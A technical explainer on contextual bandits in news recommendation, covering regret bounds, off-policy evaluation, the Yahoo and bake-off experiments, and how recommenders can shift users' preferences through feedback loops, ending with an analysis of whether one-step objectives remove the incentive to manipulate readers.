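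These rules use only the current reader's features, the predicted rewards for her and the uncertainty in those predictions. None of them includes a forecast of what she will be like on her next visit.

### What the regret guarantees assume

The table gives the proven growth of regret for each approach, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. T is the number of visits, K the number of actions and d the number of features.

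| Approach | Main assumptions | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch-greedy | Visits are independent draws from one distribution | T^(2/3) |
| A variant of LinUCB | Rewards are linear in the features, and contexts don't react to the learner | √(dT) |
| Linear Thompson sampling | Rewards are linear in the features | d^(3/2)√T |
| SquareCB | The model class contains the true reward function, and the regression method predicts well on any sequence | √(KT × regression error) |

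The confidence interval that Li and colleagues use for LinUCB requires the rewards in an article's record to be independent of one another, given the readers who saw it. In a running system, earlier clicks help decide which readers see the article later, which breaks that condition. As Agrawal and Goyal explain, the √(dT) proofs are for SupLinUCB rather than LinUCB itself. SupLinUCB is a more complicated algorithm that uses the upper-confidence method as a subroutine.

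Their theorem for Thompson sampling holds even if rewards don't follow a normal distribution, although the algorithm draws from one. But the distribution it draws from has to be very wide, with v = R√(9d ln(T/δ)), where R measures the noise in the rewards. For six features, 10,000 visits, δ = 0.05 and R = 1, v is about 26. The draw for an article with 1,000 showings would then have a standard deviation of about 0.8, when click rates are around 0.1. A news site that used this v would pick articles almost at random for a long time. In practice v has to be far smaller, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

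SquareCB's guarantee depends on how well the regression method learns. "Regression error" in the table is the method's total squared error over the run, minus that of the best model in its class. For a linear model with d weights, it grows as d log(T/d), which gives regret of about √(dKT). For neural networks whose weights stay within certain limits, Foster and Rakhlin show that the best possible rate for regret is T^(3/4). Over a million visits, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and √T is 1,000, so a more flexible model can have much higher regret in the worst case. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* adds that SquareCB has the best possible regret for a model class whenever its regression method is the best possible for that class.

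The assumption most likely to fail is that the model can represent the true rewards. If a linear model's predictions are off by up to some fixed amount even with the best weights, SquareCB's regret bound gains a term equal to that amount times √K times T, as *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) sets out. This term grows in proportion to both T and the model's error, so more visits don't remove it, but a small error adds proportionately little to the bound. Upper-confidence methods offer less protection, and *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* warns that their regret can be "uncontrolled" when their modeling assumptions fail.

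The regret bounds for Thompson sampling and SquareCB hold even when an adversary picks each context after seeing the learner's earlier actions. But regret doesn't measure how those actions affect who arrives later, so a site could meet the bound while driving its best readers away.

### Testing a new policy on old logs

A site that has run a randomized policy can use its log of contexts, actions and rewards to estimate how well another policy would have done, without trying it on anyone. It can also learn from the log by searching for the policy with the highest estimated value.

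Suppose the old policy showed every reader article A with probability 0.8 and article B with probability 0.2. The new policy would show A to sports readers and B to politics readers. The reward this time is the share of the article the reader reads, from 0 to 1.

Averaging the rewards from only the rows where the two policies agree gives the wrong value for the new policy. Say the new policy shows A to sports readers, who finish half of it on average, and B to politics readers, who finish 70%. With equal numbers of each group, the new policy is worth 0.60. The old policy showed A four times as often as B, so the matching rows contain four sports readers for every politics reader, and their average reward tends to 0.54.

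The inverse-propensity estimator corrects the balance. The propensity is the probability with which the logging policy chose the action it took. Dividing by it gives more weight to rows that the old policy made rare:

V̂ = (1/n) × the sum over all rows k of [π(aₖ | xₖ) / pₖ] × rₖ.

Here π is the new policy and pₖ is the propensity in row k. If the new policy is deterministic, π is 1 in rows where it agrees with the log and 0 elsewhere. A log of five rows might look like this:

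| Row | Reader | Shown | Propensity | Reward | New policy's choice | Weight | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sports | A | 0.8 | 0.6 | A | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Politics | A | 0.8 | 0.3 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Politics | B | 0.2 | 0.8 | B | 5 | 4.00 |
| 4 | Sports | B | 0.2 | 0.2 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Sports | A | 0.8 | 0.5 | A | 1.25 | 0.625 |

The weighted rewards add up to 5.375, and dividing by five rows gives 1.075. This is impossible because nobody can finish more than a whole article. The estimator is unbiased, so its average over many such logs would be right, but the estimate from a single short log can be far off. Row 3 alone supplies three quarters of the total because the old policy rarely showed B.

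Small propensities make this worse. Suppose politics readers click on B 8% of the time. Estimating that rate with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 16,000 politics readers in the log if the propensity is 0.2, and about 160,000 if it is 0.02.

### Why the log must include propensities

The weights in the table come from the propensity column, which can't be recovered from the rest of the log. A learner's probabilities change whenever it updates, so working them out afterwards would require the exact state of the model on every visit. Thompson sampling draws an action without computing that action's probability, so the site has to calculate the probability separately or estimate it by repeating the draw many times.

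LinUCB chooses one article with certainty, so the propensity is 1 for that article and 0 for the rest. The estimator can evaluate a new policy only if the old policy gave some chance to every action the new one might take. Recording LinUCB's propensities therefore isn't enough to evaluate a policy that might choose other articles, because the log has no data on those choices to reweight.

Some logs lack exact propensities, the probabilities with which the old policy chose each item. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) notes that engineering constraints often prevent web search and advertising systems from recording them perfectly. The site must then estimate these probabilities, and errors in the estimates bias the result.

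### The doubly robust correction

Another way to evaluate a policy is to fit a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the reward, then average its predictions for the actions the new policy would take. Dudík and colleagues call this the direct method. It avoids the large weights, but any error in the model carries over into the estimate.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted data only to correct it:

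V̂ = (1/n) × the sum over all rows k of { r̂(xₖ, π) + [π(aₖ | xₖ) / pₖ] × (rₖ − r̂(xₖ, aₖ)) }.

The term r̂(xₖ, π) is the predicted reward if the new policy had chosen. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for sports readers who see A and 0.7 for politics readers who see B. Row 3 then contributes 0.7 + 5 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 1.2 instead of 4.00, because the weight of 5 multiplies only the prediction error of 0.1, not the whole reward of 0.8. Row 1 contributes 0.625, and rows 2, 4 and 5 contribute 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 0.705, compared with 0.58 for the direct method and 1.075 for inverse propensity.

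"Doubly robust" means that the estimate is unbiased if either the reward model or the propensities are correct. When both are somewhat wrong, their errors are multiplied together. Suppose the model overpredicts by 0.1 everywhere and each propensity used is a ninth too large, which makes each weight a tenth too small. The doubly robust estimate is then off by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The direct method would be off by 0.1, and inverse propensity scoring by a tenth of the policy's true value, or 0.06 for a policy worth 0.60.

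Statisticians had used doubly robust estimation for decades when *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) brought it to contextual bandits. To test it, Dudík and colleagues took nine public classification datasets with between 4 and 26 categories. They treated each category as an action, chose actions uniformly at random and hid the results of the actions not chosen. They knew the hidden results, so they could compare each estimate with the truth. They repeated the test 500 times per dataset. Inverse propensity and the doubly robust method showed no bias, while the direct method showed substantial bias. The doubly robust estimates also varied less than those from inverse propensity, and they produced policies that made fewer errors on every dataset.

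The gain is smaller for clicks, because a reward model can't predict which individual readers will click. In the example where politics readers click on B 8% of the time and the propensity is 0.2, even a perfect reward model would reduce the variance by about 6%.

All three estimators also treat the stream of contexts as fixed. They average over the readers in the log, changing which article each reader would have seen but not which readers would have come. Dudík and colleagues explicitly assume that contexts are independent draws that don't depend on earlier actions. They contrast this with medical research on sequences of treatments, where a treatment typically has a lasting effect on the patient's state.

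Suppose that showing B to politics readers made more people return as politics readers, until they were 70% of the audience. The new policy's average reward would then be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64 per visit. The estimators would still tend to 0.60, because the old log has equal numbers of each group. A site that uses these estimates to choose between policies therefore ignores any gain or loss that comes from a policy changing its readers.

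### The Yahoo experiment

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on the Today Module, the most prominent panel of Yahoo's front page. For a small random share of visits in May 2009, Yahoo had picked the main article at random from a pool that human editors refreshed every hour. The researchers used one day of these visits, about 4.7 million, to tune each algorithm, and a week of them, about 36 million, to compare the algorithms.

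The comparison used a replay method, which *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) describes in more detail. The tester feeds logged visits to an algorithm one at a time. If the algorithm picks the article that the reader saw, it receives the recorded click or non-click and learns from it. Otherwise the tester discards the visit. If each logged article was chosen uniformly at random from K candidates, about one visit in K survives, and the surviving visits have the same distribution as live traffic. Like the inverse-propensity estimator, replay requires that an algorithm's choices don't affect who visits next.

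The researchers had more than a thousand facts about each reader, including age, sex, location and past behavior on Yahoo, and compressed them into six numbers. Five described how close the reader was to each of five typical groups, and the sixth was a constant. They then divided the traffic into a learning part, where the algorithm explored, and a deployment part, where the site showed whatever looked best so far. The table gives click rates as multiples of the rate from choosing at random.

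| Algorithm | Deployment, all data | Learning, all data | Deployment, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, no reader features | 1.596 | 1.326 | 1.234 |
| Upper confidence bound, no reader features | 1.594 | 1.569 | 1.354 |
| ε-greedy, reader features | 1.769 | 1.309 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB | 1.795 | 1.647 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB with shared features | 1.730 | 1.663 | 1.482 |

In the paper, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than ε-greedy without features. Most of that gain came from using the features, since ε-greedy with the same features got 10.8% more. LinUCB's way of exploring made a larger difference on the learning traffic, where LinUCB scored 1.647 and ε-greedy with features scored 1.309. LinUCB reached a similar policy while showing poor articles to fewer readers.

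Better exploration also helped more when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, the version of LinUCB that shares some weights across all articles beat ε-greedy without features by 20.1%, because a click on one article also improved the algorithm's estimates for others. Each figure comes from a single run on one week of traffic from one website, so a small difference between two algorithms is weak evidence that one is better.

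### The bake-off

In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Alberto Bietti, Alekh Agarwal and John Langford compared algorithms across many kinds of data. They collected 525 classification datasets, on subjects from medicine to text, and eight datasets with more complicated scoring. They turned each into a bandit problem as Dudík and colleagues had, by telling the algorithm only whether the label it chose was right.

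The comparison included greedy choice, ε-greedy and RegCB, which extends LinUCB's optimism to other regression models. Bagging, an approximation of Thompson sampling, trained several policies on randomly reweighted copies of the data and combined their votes. Cover-NU kept a diverse set of good policies and explored only among the actions they recommended. The comparison did not include SquareCB.

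The researchers compared each pair of methods by counting the datasets on which one did significantly better and subtracting those on which it did significantly worse. With fixed settings on 330 datasets they hadn't used for tuning, RegCB came first, with a net lead of 68 datasets over ε-greedy but only 7 over greedy. Greedy led ε-greedy by 54. Most of the datasets had only two actions and many were small, which may have favored methods that explore little.

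The ranking also depended on how answers were scored and how settings were chosen. Scoring a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0, instead of 0 and −1, raised RegCB's lead over greedy from 7 to 64. When the researchers chose the best settings for each dataset separately, Cover-NU ranked first and led greedy by 93. Cover-NU had the most settings to adjust, and a live site usually can't try them all and keep the best.

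The doubly robust correction beat plain inverse propensity scoring by a net 42 datasets in bagging but lost to it by a net 63 in ε-greedy. The best results in both came from a third approach, which fits the reward model directly and weights each row of the log by one over its propensity.

ε-greedy finished last in the main comparison but produced the most useful logs. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford used each method's log to estimate the value of choosing actions uniformly at random, which they could calculate exactly. Logs from greedy, RegCB and Cover-NU gave poor estimates because these methods had concentrated on a few actions. ε-greedy had tried everything, so its logs could answer almost any later question about other policies. A site therefore has to decide how many clicks it will give up now for the ability to test new ideas later.

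The datasets don't change over time, and the label an algorithm chooses can't affect the next example. The bake-off is therefore strong evidence of how well these algorithms perform when the bandit assumption holds, but it gives no evidence about what they do when that assumption fails.

### Neural networks and language models

A linear model can miss patterns that a neural network would find, such as an article that appeals to young readers in the morning and older ones at night. NeuralUCB, from 2020, predicts rewards with a neural network and keeps LinUCB's square-root bonus, but replaces the reader's features in it with the network's gradient. NeuralTS does the same for Thompson sampling. The theoretical guarantees for these methods are less secure than those for linear ones. According to *Learning to Attack* (2026), early work proved sublinear regret for neural bandits, but later work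 showed that these bounds become linear under certain assumptions.

Updating a large network after each click is slow. *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Loh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training the network beforehand to place each pair of reader and article at a point in space, so that pairs with similar rewards lie close together. To judge a new pair, the algorithm averages the clicks on nearby past pairs, giving closer ones more weight. It then builds a beta distribution from that average and the amount of nearby data, and applies Thompson sampling. For example, an average of 5% with the equivalent of 20 nearby showings gives the distribution counts of 1 click and 19 non-clicks.

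The method adds new clicks to its lookup immediately, without retraining. It had 5.7% lower regret than the next best algorithm on four standard datasets, and got 12.4% more clicks than other algorithms on a public dataset of Microsoft news traffic.

In a large catalog, a learner can spend thousands of visits on unpromising items. *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (Zhu, An and Ji, 2026) addresses this by stacking three bandits. The top one picks broad aspects such as genre or mood, the middle one picks specific tags within them, and the bottom one picks an item with those tags. Each rating updates all three. Adding this structure to LinUCB, NeuralUCB and NeuralTS lowered regret on film, music and shopping data for both existing and new users.

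Some neural bandits don't estimate uncertainty. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* uses REINFORCE, a 1992 method in which a network outputs the probability of each action. The method explores by choosing actions at random according to these probabilities, and after each round, training adjusts the network to raise the expected reward.

A language model can also serve as the learner. The simplest version puts earlier contexts, actions and rewards into the prompt and asks for the next action. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model predict each action's reward several times. The program treats the spread of these predictions as uncertainty and, as in LinUCB, picks the action with the highest average plus spread. With 77 possible actions and five predictions for each, one decision takes 385 calls to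 the model. A variant that asks about all the actions in one prompt needs fewer calls.

In a simulated film recommender where rewards depended on the text of descriptions, the single-prompt variant had a regret of 2.6, compared with 10.2 for LinUCB. LinUCB did best when rewards were linear in numerical features. Berdica and colleagues also tried ordinary bandits on text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Across their experiments, these bandits were at least as accurate as the language-model bandits and cost much less to run.

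The language models in these tests, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, were already old in 2026, and newer ones might predict rewards better. The difference in computation would be harder to remove, because a site that serves millions of visits can compute an embedding once per article and reuse it for every reader.

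## What does a bandit leave out by assuming that its actions do not change the user?

A bandit's model allows for an article to get a click, but not for it to change the person who reads it. Gilbert and colleagues describe what this assumption leaves out by distinguishing three kinds of feedback, which they illustrate with a thermostat.

In control feedback, an action changes the environment, and the learner observes the result and reacts to it. A thermostat turns on the furnace, measures a warmer room and turns the furnace off. In behavioral feedback, rewards from past actions change the policy. A smart thermostat that has let the room get too cold may learn to start the furnace sooner. In exogenous feedback, the wider domain changes in response to the deployed system, in ways that the system's model leaves out. If smart thermostats become common, people may expect finer control of their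 heating, and a region's demand for electricity may shift.

| Feedback | Example on a news site |
|---|---|
| Control | A reader who keeps seeing budget articles becomes more interested in politics, and the site responds to her new interests |
| Behavioral | Clicks on the budget article lead the site to show it to more readers like her |
| Exogenous | Writers start producing the kind of headline that the site favors |

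According to Gilbert and colleagues, a contextual bandit has behavioral feedback, because it reacts to what it observes, but not control feedback, because in the model its actions never affect a later context. Real readers may still change. Gilbert and colleagues write that the environment's dynamics are then "offloaded as exo-feedback", so the model leaves out an article's effect on its reader and the site's effect on writers. Their conclusion that bandit algorithms are not optimized to manipulate depends on this omission.

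### Why the best action now is also best in the long run

A short proof shows why a bandit has nothing to plan for. Let Q(x, a) be the value of taking action a in context x and choosing as well as possible afterwards, and let V(x′) be the value of continuing from context x′. In an MDP, the Bellman equation splits the value of an action into the reward now and the discounted value of what follows:

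Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ Σ P(x′ | x, a) V(x′).

The sum runs over all possible next contexts. If the next context doesn't depend on the action, this becomes

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ Σ P(x′ | x) V(x′).

The second term no longer depends on the action *a*, so it adds the same number to the value of every action and can't change which action is best. Picking the action with the highest immediate reward is therefore optimal at any discount factor.

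The proof holds even if contexts depend on earlier contexts. Some contexts can lead to a better future than others, as long as the learner's current action doesn't affect that future. The proof assumes the expected rewards are known, so it doesn't cover the need to explore.

The result changes once actions affect readers. A politics reader in the earlier example clicks on A with probability 0.03 and on B with probability 0.08. Suppose she visits repeatedly, and each showing of A has a 5% chance of permanently turning her into a sports reader, who clicks on A with probability 0.10. The table compares always showing her B with showing her A once and then whichever article she is more likely to click on.

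| Discount factor γ | A once, then the article that suits her | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.759 | 0.800 |
| 0.99 | 8.049 | 8.000 |

With γ = 0.99, showing A yields more expected discounted clicks than showing B. The site gives up 0.05 clicks now for a 5% chance of gaining 0.02 clicks on every later visit. A bandit with the correct click rates would still show her B, because its model leaves out the 5% chance that A changes her.

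### How real sites break the assumption

In many recommenders, the context includes the reader's history on the same site. The Yahoo experiment, for example, used readers' past behavior on Yahoo. If a site shows a reader the budget article today and she clicks, tomorrow's context includes that click. If the site had shown her the match report instead, tomorrow's context would be different, so the next context depends on the action even if her tastes never change. One article may also reveal more about her than another, which would help the site choose better on later visits. A bandit that treats each visit as a separate problem does not count this benefit when it chooses an article.

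A user's tastes may change too, though the evidence on how much recommenders contribute is mixed. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of film ratings in which both the recommendations and the films users engaged with became less varied over time. It also cites studies of online news that found evidence against such narrowing, and a Facebook study in which people's own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers.

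When users' tastes change, a bandit's old estimates become inaccurate, but the bandit does not model why. Such a change is called concept drift, which Loh and colleagues define as a change over time in the distribution of rewards for the same context and action. Suppose sports readers click on article A 10% of the time in May and 12% in June. The cause could be a football tournament or months of seeing sport at the top of the page, and the bandit's estimates would move the same way in either case. To separate the two causes, the site could show a random group of readers less sport for a month and compare them with the rest.

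Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, call the second case "self-induced concept drift". The usual response to drift is to retrain the model on recent data, whatever the cause. If the site caused the drift, retraining fits the model to readers the site has already changed, and the new model then changes them further.

### A simulated user whose interests run to extremes

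Jiang and colleagues at DeepMind studied this loop in a model of a single user. Her interest in an item is a number u, and when she sees the item, she clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u)). This probability is 50% at u = 0, 73% at u = 1 and 95% at u = 3. In their simulation, a click raises her interest by a small amount δ, and seeing the item without clicking lowers it by δ.

Suppose δ is 0.01 and her interest starts at 1. The first showing raises it by 0.73 × 0.01 − 0.27 × 0.01, or about 0.0046 on average. As her interest rises, she clicks more often, so it rises faster and reaches 3 after about 280 showings. If her interest in an item starts at −1, it falls in the same way, because she usually doesn't click.

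Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. Under weak degeneracy, her interest eventually passes any limit, though it may come back. Under strong degeneracy, it goes to plus or minus infinity and doesn't come back, so her probability of clicking approaches 1 or 0.

They proved two theorems about an item that the recommender keeps showing forever:

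1. Weak degeneracy follows if, above some level of interest, a showing always has some chance of raising her interest further, and below that level it always has some chance of lowering it further. (The theorem also needs a technical continuity condition.)
2. Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, no single showing can change her interest by more than a fixed amount, and at extreme levels the average change pushes her further out by at least some minimum amount.

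Both conditions depend only on the user, not on how the recommender chooses items. With a fixed list of items, even a recommender that picks at random shows each one infinitely often. If the user meets the conditions, the recommender can affect only how fast her interests degenerate.

Jiang and colleagues compared speeds by simulating five recommenders with 100 items. Each recommender served five items per step for 5,000 steps, and the results were averaged over 30 runs. They drew the user's starting interests at random between −1 and 1, and a separate δ for each item between −0.01 and 0.01. They measured speed as the distance between the user's current and original interests, divided by the number of steps.

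| Recommender, fastest first | Which five items it served |
|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Those with the largest δ |
| Oracle | Those she was currently most interested in |
| Thompson sampling | Those with the highest random draws |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Any it had never served, then those with the highest bounds |
| Random | Any five |

Both the items served and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to about five items under every recommender except the random one. The two bandits, Thompson sampling and UCB, did not model how her interests would change. They served the items that got clicks, and the clicks made her more interested in those items.

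The optimal oracle is a poor guide to what a recommender that planned for clicks would do. Such a recommender would avoid items the user was coming to dislike, but the oracle picks items by δ alone and ignores whether she likes them. About half of its picks should start with negative interest, and her interest in most of those will fall until she almost never clicks on them. Jiang and colleagues say that the oracle maximizes long-term engagement as well as speed, but their results show that her interests move to both extremes under it.

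They also state that, by the second theorem, her interest in every item goes to infinity. This is wrong for the half of the items with a negative δ. For those items, a click lowers her interest and a non-click raises it, similar to boredom, so her interest tends to return to zero.

The researchers then looked for ways to slow the process. A larger pool of items slowed both bandits because they had more to explore. Adding a little noise to the oracle's rankings sped up the process, because the noise led the oracle to items with larger δ, but adding more noise slowed it down. Continued random exploration and a steady supply of new items worked best. Thompson sampling stopped degenerating only when five new items arrived at every step. At that rate, UCB, which always tries new items first, fills all five places with them and never uses what it has learned, so the user's interests do not change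 but she gets no personalization.

The simulation used bandits without contexts and a single user, whose interest in one item never affected her interest in another. Jiang and colleagues assumed the rule for how her interests changed rather than estimating it from data. So the simulation shows that bandits can push interests to extremes if people respond this way, but not how strongly real people respond.

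Other assumptions about users give different results. Khritankov and Pilkevich proved that random noise in a user's interest doesn't stop the loop as long as the recommender keeps serving the same items, but that occasional loss of interest does limit it. If the average δ is 0.005 and the user's interest in an item resets once in 100 steps, her average interest stays below about 0.5 by their formula. The limit held in simulations with Thompson sampling, ε-greedy and two other policies. In the simulations in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a fixed recommendation policy pulled users' opinions substantially toward the recommended content. The pull was much weaker when users responded to the drift in their opinions by clicking less.

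Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, found that when recommendations change a user's tastes, a recommender can do well while learning almost nothing about her. They represent tastes and items as arrows of length 1. The reward is the match between the user and the item, measured as the cosine of the angle between their arrows. When she sees an item she likes, her arrow turns toward it. If the match starts at 0.5 and the strength of the effect is 0.1, the match rises to about 0.83 after ten showings of the same item and about 0.97 after twenty.

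The recommender can show any item that the user likes at all, and its total regret stays below a constant however long it runs. The site's records would show excellent recommendations, even though the recommender never searched for the item that originally suited her best.

### A field experiment with sleep reminders

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a real recommender that learned from behavior the platform itself had induced. One of China's largest short-video apps wanted to discourage late-night use, so it recruited 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

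Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control users. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher among treated users, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher. The boost had changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos that a typical user received in a day.

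The researchers explain this as "forced exploration". The app had been showing some users too little celebrity content for the recommender to learn that they liked it. The reminders produced new data, which changed what the recommender showed after the campaign. Gilbert and colleagues would call this behavioral feedback, because new rewards changed the policy, and it can happen without any change in users' tastes.

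The feeds support this reading. Games, anime and sports made up a larger share of recommendations for weeks after the boost ended. In general, the categories that gained most were those that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content before the campaign. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, did not change.

Users also became more likely to watch the app's recommendations in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching within categories, but acknowledge they can't fully rule out that users became more attached to the app in general. Their theory also predicts the largest effects among users who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

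The experiment is strong evidence that the campaign raised use, because the platform assigned users at random. It is weaker evidence about why use rose, because nobody randomized whether the recommender could learn from the new data. The app ranks videos by a weighted mix of predicted watching, likes and shares, and Luo and colleagues do not describe it as a bandit. The result is still relevant to bandits, because a bandit would also learn from whatever behavior a campaign produced, without any record of the campaign's purpose.

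### Models that allow for change

Researchers have adapted the bandit model in several ways to deal with users who change. The simplest is a non-stationary bandit, in which the expected reward depends on time, so r(x, a) becomes r(x, a, t). Loh and colleagues handle the changing rewards by relying on recent examples, and *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) estimates a new table of user preferences for each time period.

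Both methods track changes in taste, but neither treats the learner's own actions as a cause. They therefore leave out control feedback and use the time variable t to account for its effects.

A rotting bandit restores a limited form of control feedback. In *Rotting Bandits* (2017), an arm's expected reward depends on how many times the learner has pulled it, and can only fall. This suits a reader who tires of a topic. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) shows that a learner given each arm's pattern of decline doesn't need to plan, even though its choices affect later rewards. Picking the arm with the highest expected reward in every round is still optimal.

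Suppose successive showings of A are worth 0.10, 0.07 and 0.04 clicks, and those of B are worth 0.08, 0.06 and 0.03. Over four rounds, the greedy learner collects 0.10, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.06. These are the four largest numbers on the two lists, so no other sequence of choices can collect more.

The result fails if interest grows with exposure. Suppose A gets an expected 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.20 clicks on successive showings, while B always gets 0.08. The greedy learner always shows B and gets 0.32 expected clicks over four rounds, but showing A throughout would get 0.39. Planning is worthwhile here because the site can raise later rewards by accepting lower ones first, but it isn't worthwhile every time an action changes the user.

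*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies prediction instead of choice, and lets the distribution of the data depend on the model in use. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate and so make the default more likely.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coin that lands heads more often when the forecast of heads is higher. With one choice of parameters, the coin initially lands heads 70% of the time. A model trained on those flips predicts 70%, and using that prediction raises the true rate to 74%. Retraining gives a forecast of 74%, which raises the rate to 74.8%. With further retraining, the forecast and the true rate both settle at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model whose forecast matches the outcome it produces in this way performatively stable.

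A model that accounts for its own influence would instead predict about 83%, which minimizes the expected squared error on the data that its forecast produces. The coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. The forecast is too high, but it makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the expected error from 0.1875 to about 0.183. Perdomo and colleagues call this model performatively optimal. Gilbert and colleagues warn that success in this setting amounts to making the population highly predictable, which may conflict with other goals. Plain retraining also influences the coin, but it doesn't choose its forecast in order to do so.

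Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the error measure is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, extended this to data that do respond strongly, with watch time as an example. Suppose a video's quality alone would earn it 2 minutes, and each minute of predicted watch time adds half a minute because the platform displays the video more prominently. Starting from a prediction of zero, retraining gives 2, 3, then 3.5 minutes, approaching 4. If each predicted minute added 1.2 minutes, the predictions would grow without limit. A penalty on large predictions can prevent this, and with a penalty of 1 in Hardt's formula, they would settle at 2.5 minutes.

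When the platform's influence is equally strong for all videos, the final predictions are proportional to quality, so the ranking is right even though the predictions are inflated. When influence varies between videos, the ranking can be wrong. A video worth 1.5 minutes that gains 0.7 minutes for each minute predicted ends up with a prediction of 5 minutes, ahead of the better video at 4.

Hardt also shows how to measure the influence. In the example, the prediction rose by 1 minute and then by half a minute, and dividing the second increase by the first gives the influence, one half. This works only if quality and influence stay fixed in the meantime. Otherwise, the platform again can't separate its own effect from outside change.

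Performative prediction restores control feedback, but its basic form assumes that a model has its full effect as soon as it is deployed. Deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution of data, so the framework cannot represent a reader who changes gradually over many visits. Perdomo and colleagues also note that any such problem can be recast as a contextual bandit problem, in which each action is an entire predictive model and the reward is its performance on the data it produces. Such a bandit could learn which model's influence raises the reward, because the immediate reward would include the effect of that influence.

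Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir (2024), in *Influencing Bandits*, study a recommender whose goal is to change its users' preferences. There are two types of user, each with a favorite item, and the recommender wants as many type 1 users as possible. In their main model, a user who likes the recommended item moves the population toward the type that favors that item, and a user who dislikes it moves the population the other way. They note that this is a special case of an MDP whose state includes the makeup of the population.

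Suppose users of each type like their own favorite item 60% of the time and the other item 20% of the time. To get the most likes, the recommender should show everyone their favorite, which leads to equal numbers of each type. To get the most type 1 users, it should show everyone item 2. Type 1 users will dislike it 80% of the time, and each dislike counts in favor of type 1. The proportion of type 1 users then approaches two thirds, and users like about 33% of recommendations, down from 60%.

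Nadkarni and colleagues proved that, in this model, making the largest expected gain in type 1 users at each step also gives the largest share of them in the long run, so the best policy does not need to plan ahead. Because the reward is the change in the population, even a learner that looks only one step ahead will try to change the population.

A designer can also use a model of changing preferences to help keep a user's preferences from changing. Dean and Morgenstern replaced the usual reward with one that measures how close the user's tastes are to her original tastes. Their algorithm shows a mix of items whose effects roughly cancel out. For example, two items that differ from her taste in opposite directions pull her equally both ways if she sees them equally often. The method needs a varied enough catalog and an estimate of her original tastes. That estimate is hard to get because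 the recommendations used to learn her tastes may also change them.

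## Does a one-step objective remove the incentive to manipulate?

Gilbert and colleagues devote one paragraph in an appendix to their white paper to the claim that bandit algorithms "are not optimized to be manipulative". They argue that these algorithms "lack the capacity to plan to manipulate over longer time horizons" because a bandit has nothing to plan for beyond exploring.

Training favors one policy over another only if it scores higher on the objective, and a bandit's objective credits each action only with the reward from its own round. Two articles that get the same number of clicks today score the same, even if one of them changes the reader so that she clicks more next month, so training doesn't favor the article that changes her. But the objective doesn't penalize that change either, so a bandit may still pick that article if it gets more clicks today.

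### A partisan article

Suppose a site chooses between a balanced article and a partisan one on every visit. A reader clicks on a balanced article with probability 0.30, whatever she has seen before. She clicks on the first partisan article she sees with probability 0.20, but seeing it permanently raises her probability of clicking on later ones to 0.60.

Always showing balanced articles earns 0.30/(1 − γ) expected discounted clicks. Always showing partisan ones earns 0.20 + 0.60γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that the partisan articles earn more when

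0.20(1 − γ) + 0.60γ > 0.30,

which is true for any γ above 0.25. With γ = 0.9, they earn 5.6 clicks and the balanced ones 3.0. A horizon of two visits is already enough, since 0.20 + 0.60 is more than 0.30 + 0.30.

A bandit that knows the click rates shows the balanced article because its rate is 0.30 and the partisan article's is 0.20. It would do the same even if changed readers clicked 99% of the time, because it compares only the click rates for the current reader. The planner shows the partisan article, giving up 0.10 expected clicks now to change the reader in a way that brings more clicks later. Gilbert and colleagues are right about this example, since only the planner engages in manipulative planning.

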